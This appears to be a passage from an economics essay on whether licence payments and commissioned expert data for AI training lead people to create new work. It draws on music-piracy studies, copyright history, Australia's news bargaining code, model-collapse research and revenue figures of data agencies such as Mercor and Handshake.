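Most evidence on how creators respond to pay predates AI. File-sharing took much of the music industry's income, and American recorded-music revenue fell by more than half between 1999, when Napster launched, and 2014. In a 2012 paper, the economist Joel Waldfogel estimated the quality of each year's new music. One measure used critics' lists of the best recordings, and others used sales and radio play to see how much people still wanted a given year's music as it aged. None showed a fall in quality after Napster.

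Costs fell at the same time as revenue. Peukert cites Waldfogel's later work, which found that digital technology made it much cheaper to create, promote and distribute books, music and films, and that the number of new works grew enormously as a result. In the newspaper example, an article that earns $700 is unprofitable when it costs $1,000 but profitable when it costs $600. Waldfogel's result therefore shows that an industry can lose half its revenue without making less or worse work if costs fall fast enough, but not that musicians ignore money. AI tools are lowering costs again, which will make it just as hard to isolate the effect of licence fees.

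Streaming also isn't a clean test of whether more revenue leads people to make more music. Waldfogel and Luis Aguiar found that in its early years, Spotify displaced about as much revenue from sales as it brought in. When the industry's revenue began to grow again, home recording and online distribution were still making music easier to release.

Kristelia García, who proposed the compulsory access licence, studied with James Hicks and Justin McCrary how long recordings keep earning. Using weekly sales and streaming counts, they found that the typical recording's commercial half-life is a matter of months and that even hits fade quickly, although streaming seems to be lengthening the half-life. A recording with a six-month half-life would earn 94% of its lifetime income in its first two years. Someone deciding whether to make a record therefore has little reason to count on a fee that an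 AI developer might pay for the catalogue a decade later. The three researchers make a related argument against very long copyright terms, though they don't claim to measure how copyright affects the number of new recordings.

Past changes in copyright law show the difference between paying for old work and paying for new work most clearly. Peukert cites two kinds of evidence:

- **New rights.** Parts of Italy gained copyright when Napoleon brought French law there. Giorcelli and Moser (2020) found that composers in those places went on to write substantially more operas, and better ones.
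- **Longer rights.** Britain in 1814 and the United States in 1998 extended copyright terms that were already long. Prices rose, and the extensions led to little or no new work.

When Italian composers first gained copyright, they could earn income from operas they had yet to write. Much of the benefit of later copyright extensions went to owners of existing work, and the extra years of protection for new work were too far in the future to affect many decisions. A flat licence fee for an archive resembles those extensions because it pays for work that already exists.

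Peukert also cites research by the economist Ruth Towse, who found that artists spend more time on their art when they expect it to pay better. But studies of blood donation and other unpaid service suggest that money can weaken people's wish to help. Contributors to Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Unsplash are more like volunteers than professional artists, so small payments might reduce their contributions.

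### Newsroom hiring in Australia

Australia is the closest precedent for technology companies paying publishers. Its News Media Bargaining Code, which became law in 2021, lets the government force a platform to negotiate with news publishers and accept an arbitrator's price if the talks fail. Google and Meta signed contracts with most of the large publishers before the government used that power. Rod Sims, who ran the competition authority when it designed the code, put the payments at more than A$200 million a year.

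The public broadcaster ABC used its share of the money to create more than 50 regional journalism jobs. In March 2024 Meta said it would not renew its contracts, and three months later Nine, which owns The Sydney Morning Herald, announced up to 200 job cuts and partly blamed the loss of Meta's payments.

This is the best available sign that a fixed payment can affect how much journalism a company produces. Like the non-profit newsroom that spends its flat fee on reporting, the ABC doesn't have to make a profit. Nine does, and its cuts suggest that commercial publishers may also spend a flat fee on journalists, or at least that losing the fee makes them cut staff sooner.

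But neither case shows how many jobs the payments created. The contracts are confidential, and the code doesn't require publishers to spend the money on journalism. Advertising recovered from the pandemic in 2021 and was weak again by 2024, so newsrooms would probably have hired and then cut some staff anyway. Nearly all the large publishers got money at about the same time, so there are few similar newsrooms that weren't paid to compare them with.

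### What a test of AI licence income would need

None of these studies measures whether people made more work after they received AI licence money. The obvious test would compare publishers that signed with similar ones that didn't, and count their journalists and original articles before and after. But developers tend to choose large, successful publishers, which might have hired more people anyway. Publishers may also sign because they are losing readers to AI, and a fee could then slow cuts to staff and articles without increasing either.

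The *Bartz* settlement might allow a better comparison, because authors whose books were registered in time will receive money while authors of similar books get nothing. Researchers could count what both groups publish over the next few years, though they would have to allow for large publishers being more likely than self-published authors to register books. Because the payment is for past copying, the comparison would show only whether a lump sum gives authors time to write, not how they would respond to a price for their next book.

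Payments linked to use are closer to the per-article fee in the newspaper example, and researchers could track how publishers respond to them. Google's unexplained monthly payments wouldn't help much, because an editor who doesn't know which articles earned the money can't commission more like them. A contract that states its price per use, such as People Inc.'s with Microsoft, would allow a better test if the publisher released its output and income by subject. Researchers could then see whether it published more on the subjects that paid best. They could also begin to test the prediction of Farboodi and colleagues that a dominant buyer will pay for too little new work, especially original work.

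## Do future models need licensed works, or human data made to order

Whether licence money leads to new work matters to AI developers only if future models need that work. Most arguments about licensing rest on the assumption that they do. In Peukert's welfare model, for example, AI becomes less valuable as its training data ages. Developers still pay for new human work, but they now order much of it directly instead of licensing published work.

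### Model collapse and what limits it

The best-known argument that models need a steady supply of human writing comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this decline model collapse.

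When models train on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a million, and a model generates a million sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it from them.

But the experiment discarded the human text after the first round, and a real developer would keep it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches. In their simplest case, which fits a linear formula to data, the nth model has n times the error of the first if each round's output replaces the earlier data. If the output is added to the earlier data, the error is the first model's error multiplied by:

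1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

The tenth model therefore has 10 times the original error in the first case and 1.55 times in the second, even though human data is by then only a tenth of the mix. In the second case, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the original, however many rounds follow. Small models of text, images and molecules behaved broadly similarly.

Generated text can harm a model even when developers keep human data in the training set. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that if even 1% of a training set is synthetic, making the set larger can stop improving the model. Developers therefore benefit from knowing which text people wrote. This supports García's view that archives from before 2022 have become more valuable, but it gives developers a reason to keep older text and little reason to pay for new work. Much of the older text is also in public web archives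 that any developer can download.

### Rewriting and practice

Developers have also found ways to get more out of the human text they have. In 2025 the data company DatologyAI reported that a model learned up to 7.7 times faster from web pages rewritten by another model than from a baseline of ordinary web text. The rewritten pages still take their facts from human authors, so this method adds no new knowledge.

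Reinforcement learning needs less human writing. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to raise a model's score on a hard mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70% without showing it any worked solutions. Later that year, another Chinese team trained a model on programming problems it had made up itself. Both teams began with a model already trained on trillions of words of mostly human text, so reinforcement learning has replaced some new human work but not the existing text that models are first trained on.

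Practice also requires a way to check the answer. A computer can run a program or verify a number, but it can't easily tell whether a tax plan suits a client or whether an engineer read a well's data correctly. In those fields a person has to write the problem and decide what counts as a good answer, and developers have to pay for that work.

### What goes stale

Peukert argues that models trained on a fixed archive inevitably lose relevance. How quickly this happens depends on the model's purpose. The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

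| What a developer needs | How fast it goes stale | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| News and prices | Hours or days | Retrieval from publishers and data feeds |
| Users' tastes and habits | Days | The developer's own products |
| New software, laws and products | Months | Official documents, retrieval and commissioned data |
| Professional skills | Years, but few people write them down | Commissioned data |
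| General language ability | Many years | The existing stock |

A chatbot can look up yesterday's election result without new training, so publishers of current news have a better case for a retrieval licence than for a training licence. General language ability is harder to test on its own. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2023) trained models on web text from different years and found that they did worse when the tests came from a different year than the web text, even after further training on the task. But the tests included news and tweets, so they measured knowledge of events as well as language.

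Peukert's own evidence comes from the news-recommendation experiment that Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) ran with a large German news site for more than twenty weeks and reported in *The Editor and the Algorithm*. On each visit, the site randomly showed the reader either the front page as an editor had arranged it or a version in which an algorithm picked the fourth article. The algorithm's choice drew about 4% more clicks on average. The editor did better when the algorithm had data from three or fewer of the reader's visits, but after 50 visits the algorithm drew 18.5% more clicks. Further data on the reader added little.

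In January 2018, a coding error cut the algorithm off from new data on individual readers for six days. Clicks on its choices fell to 11% below clicks on the editor's, though the drop was smaller for readers with a long record.

The error affected records of readers' clicks, not the supply of articles. A publisher's licence wouldn't normally include such records, which AI companies collect from their own users.

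Claussen and colleagues point out that fast-ageing data lowers the barrier to entry, since a newcomer doesn't have to match an incumbent's archive. The newcomer still needs users, but having more of them helped the algorithm only with readers whose tastes were close to average, which limits the advantage of a very large company.

### When lost content harms a model

In his 2026 article, the source of the three-part test for a standard licence, Frank Fagan considers which kinds of work it would hurt to lose. He calls work "baseline" if its makers would keep it open without licence income, such as academic research, government publications, open-source documentation and articles from rich newspapers. "At-risk" work comes from small specialist producers close to breaking even, who might close or put up a paywall if AI answers took their visitors. Work in between is "transitional", and Fagan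 would monitor it without paying for it.

One at-risk example is Gearspace, a forum where audio engineers have discussed their craft for many years. If it blocked AI companies' crawlers, Fagan expects models would lose specialist knowledge that developers couldn't easily find elsewhere. The New York Times, by contrast, has enough other income to keep publishing, so Fagan sees its decision to block crawlers as a bargaining tactic.

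Fagan's licence would pay at-risk producers roughly what it costs to keep going, including hosting and moderation, and would let them opt out. If distributing small sums would use up the fund, a lottery among eligible producers could replace exact payments. Baseline producers would get nothing, partly because some might close their sites to qualify. Fagan would extend the licence only if withdrawals affected a large share of some category and measurably weakened models, and doesn't think that has happened yet.

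This is a better target for public money than an equal payment to everyone, but there is little evidence of harm. Fagan doesn't report any test comparing models trained with and without Gearspace. A developer that has already copied the forum keeps the old posts, so blocking it would only cut off new ones. The fee would go to the forum's operator, who could use it to keep the site running without giving engineers a reason to post. Fagan counts most user posts as baseline because people write them for reputation or to help others, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse in questions on Stack Overflow.

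### What experts make to order

Commissioned data is human work made to order for AI training. At first this mostly meant labelling images or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Now developers also pay lawyers, doctors and engineers to write hard questions, model answers and marking schemes, and to build simulated workplaces.

Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese article about the American student job site Handshake, explains why some fields need data made to order. Programmers have left a vast public record of their work on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a computer can check whether code runs. Petroleum engineers leave no such record, so if a developer's model fails at some oil and gas task, Handshake looks for people who have done that job and finds out which files and software they use. The experts help rebuild that setting on a computer and write tasks and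 scoring rules, so that the model can practise there as it would on programming problems.

According to the article, the computing power developers use for this later stage of training is approaching what they use for the initial reading of text. Mercor, a competitor, bought Deeptune in 2026. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune's team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

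According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, experts usually earn an hourly rate, and the agency adds a charge for finding them and checking their work. Mercor said in October 2025 that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. The buyer's money funds work that nobody would otherwise have done, which is true of few archive licences.

### Revenue and the workers' share

Four agencies have published or leaked figures, though not for the same period.

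| Agency | Latest revenue figure | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about $3 billion a year at October's rate | About two-thirds |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion in 2025 | Not known |
| Handshake's AI business | About $1 billion a year | 60–70% |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | Not known |

Mercor's half-year figure comes from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, and the October rate is an estimate by the research firm Sacra. Surge's revenue comes from Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026), and Scale's comes from TBPN Digest's *bootstrapped surge ai quietly surpassed scale ai with 1b revenue* (2025). Neither figure is audited.

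The agencies' latest figures, excluding Scale, add up to about $5.4 billion a year. Licensing brings in much less. About fifty publisher deals since 2023 are worth an estimated $3 billion, or about $1 billion a year if the payments cover three years. Even the Copyright Alliance's $2.5 billion for the whole licensing market, which includes access and retrieval, is less than half the agencies' total. Mercor took in nearly as much in six months as the $677.3 million total that Jia and colleagues found for fifteen licensing deals, most of which run for several years.

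The difference is even larger for the people who do the work. At these rates, Mercor and Handshake together would pass on at least $2.6 billion a year to workers, while most known licensing deals have no stated payment to the people who made the works.

However, the workers' share of revenue may fall. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the leaked documents, reports that Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company expects 56% by 2030. If nearly all its direct costs are pay, the workers' share would drop from about 73% in 2025 to 44% in 2030. Some of that drop could come from selling more software rather than paying people less.

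The money is also probably spread unevenly. Foody writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Split evenly among them, two-thirds of $3 billion would be $400 a year each, or less than five hours' work at $85 an hour. Most of the five million probably do very little paid work, and a much smaller group does most of it.

### Is the commissioned market concentrated?

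In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then the best-known agency, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, reportedly moved their work elsewhere, and other agencies grew quickly, which suggests that controlling one agency does not mean controlling the supply of human data. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reports that Scale expects its AI applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months.

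Meta's purchase didn't lock up the supply because experts can register with several agencies. New agencies can also enter quickly. Handshake built its AI business from nothing in just over a year. TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷* reports that AfterQuery, a newer data company, was valued at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly at $3.2 billion in September.

The buyers are far more concentrated than the sellers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. Hornstein, in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, sees a risk to Mercor if one of them switches to a competitor. Meta has already suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Mercor's revenue kept growing anyway, so no single buyer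 seems to control the market. But new agencies do little to raise experts' pay if they all sell to the same few developers. Mercor forecasts that foundation-model companies will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, which would improve the experts' position.

Commissioned data may also do more than licensing to protect the largest AI developers from competition. The buyer normally owns work made to order, so it is exclusive, unlike most news licences. A start-up can't copy this work from the web, and a court ruling that training is fair use wouldn't give the start-up access to it. Foody argues that a smaller company can start from a free model and train it for its own needs with a fraction of the resources leading developers use. That is plausible for a company that wants an accounting assistant, but much less so for one trying to match the leading general models.

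Demand may not last either. Handshake is developing software to grade models' work automatically, and developers no longer have to buy human data for skills their models have mastered. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, expects each new generation of models to need harder tasks. Revenue so far supports his view, but it wouldn't show whether demand is about to fall.

### Work that developers are unlikely to commission

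Developers commission work that teaches a model a reusable skill and that someone can grade, and local reporting meets neither condition. An account of last night's council meeting teaches a model almost nothing, and its value is in telling residents what happened. A developer could hire reporters to supply its chatbot with this news, but if each answer were worth one cent, a $1,000 article would have to be used in 100,000 answers to cover its cost. Competing chatbots could also repeat the facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

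Fiction is a partial exception, since agencies hire writers. But the writers mainly judge a model's answers, and any stories they write go to the developer rather than to readers. One more novel adds almost nothing to a general model, and no scoring rubric can reliably separate a good novel from a competent one. A developer therefore has little reason to cover a novelist's living costs for the two or three years a book may take.

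Developers have even less reason to pay for open discussion, because they can get much of what it offers for free. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an implicit exchange in which people get a free or cheap AI service and the company gets the right to learn from what they type. When a programmer asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it on a public forum, the chatbot's developer can train on the whole conversation if its terms allow, but other programmers never see the question or the answer.
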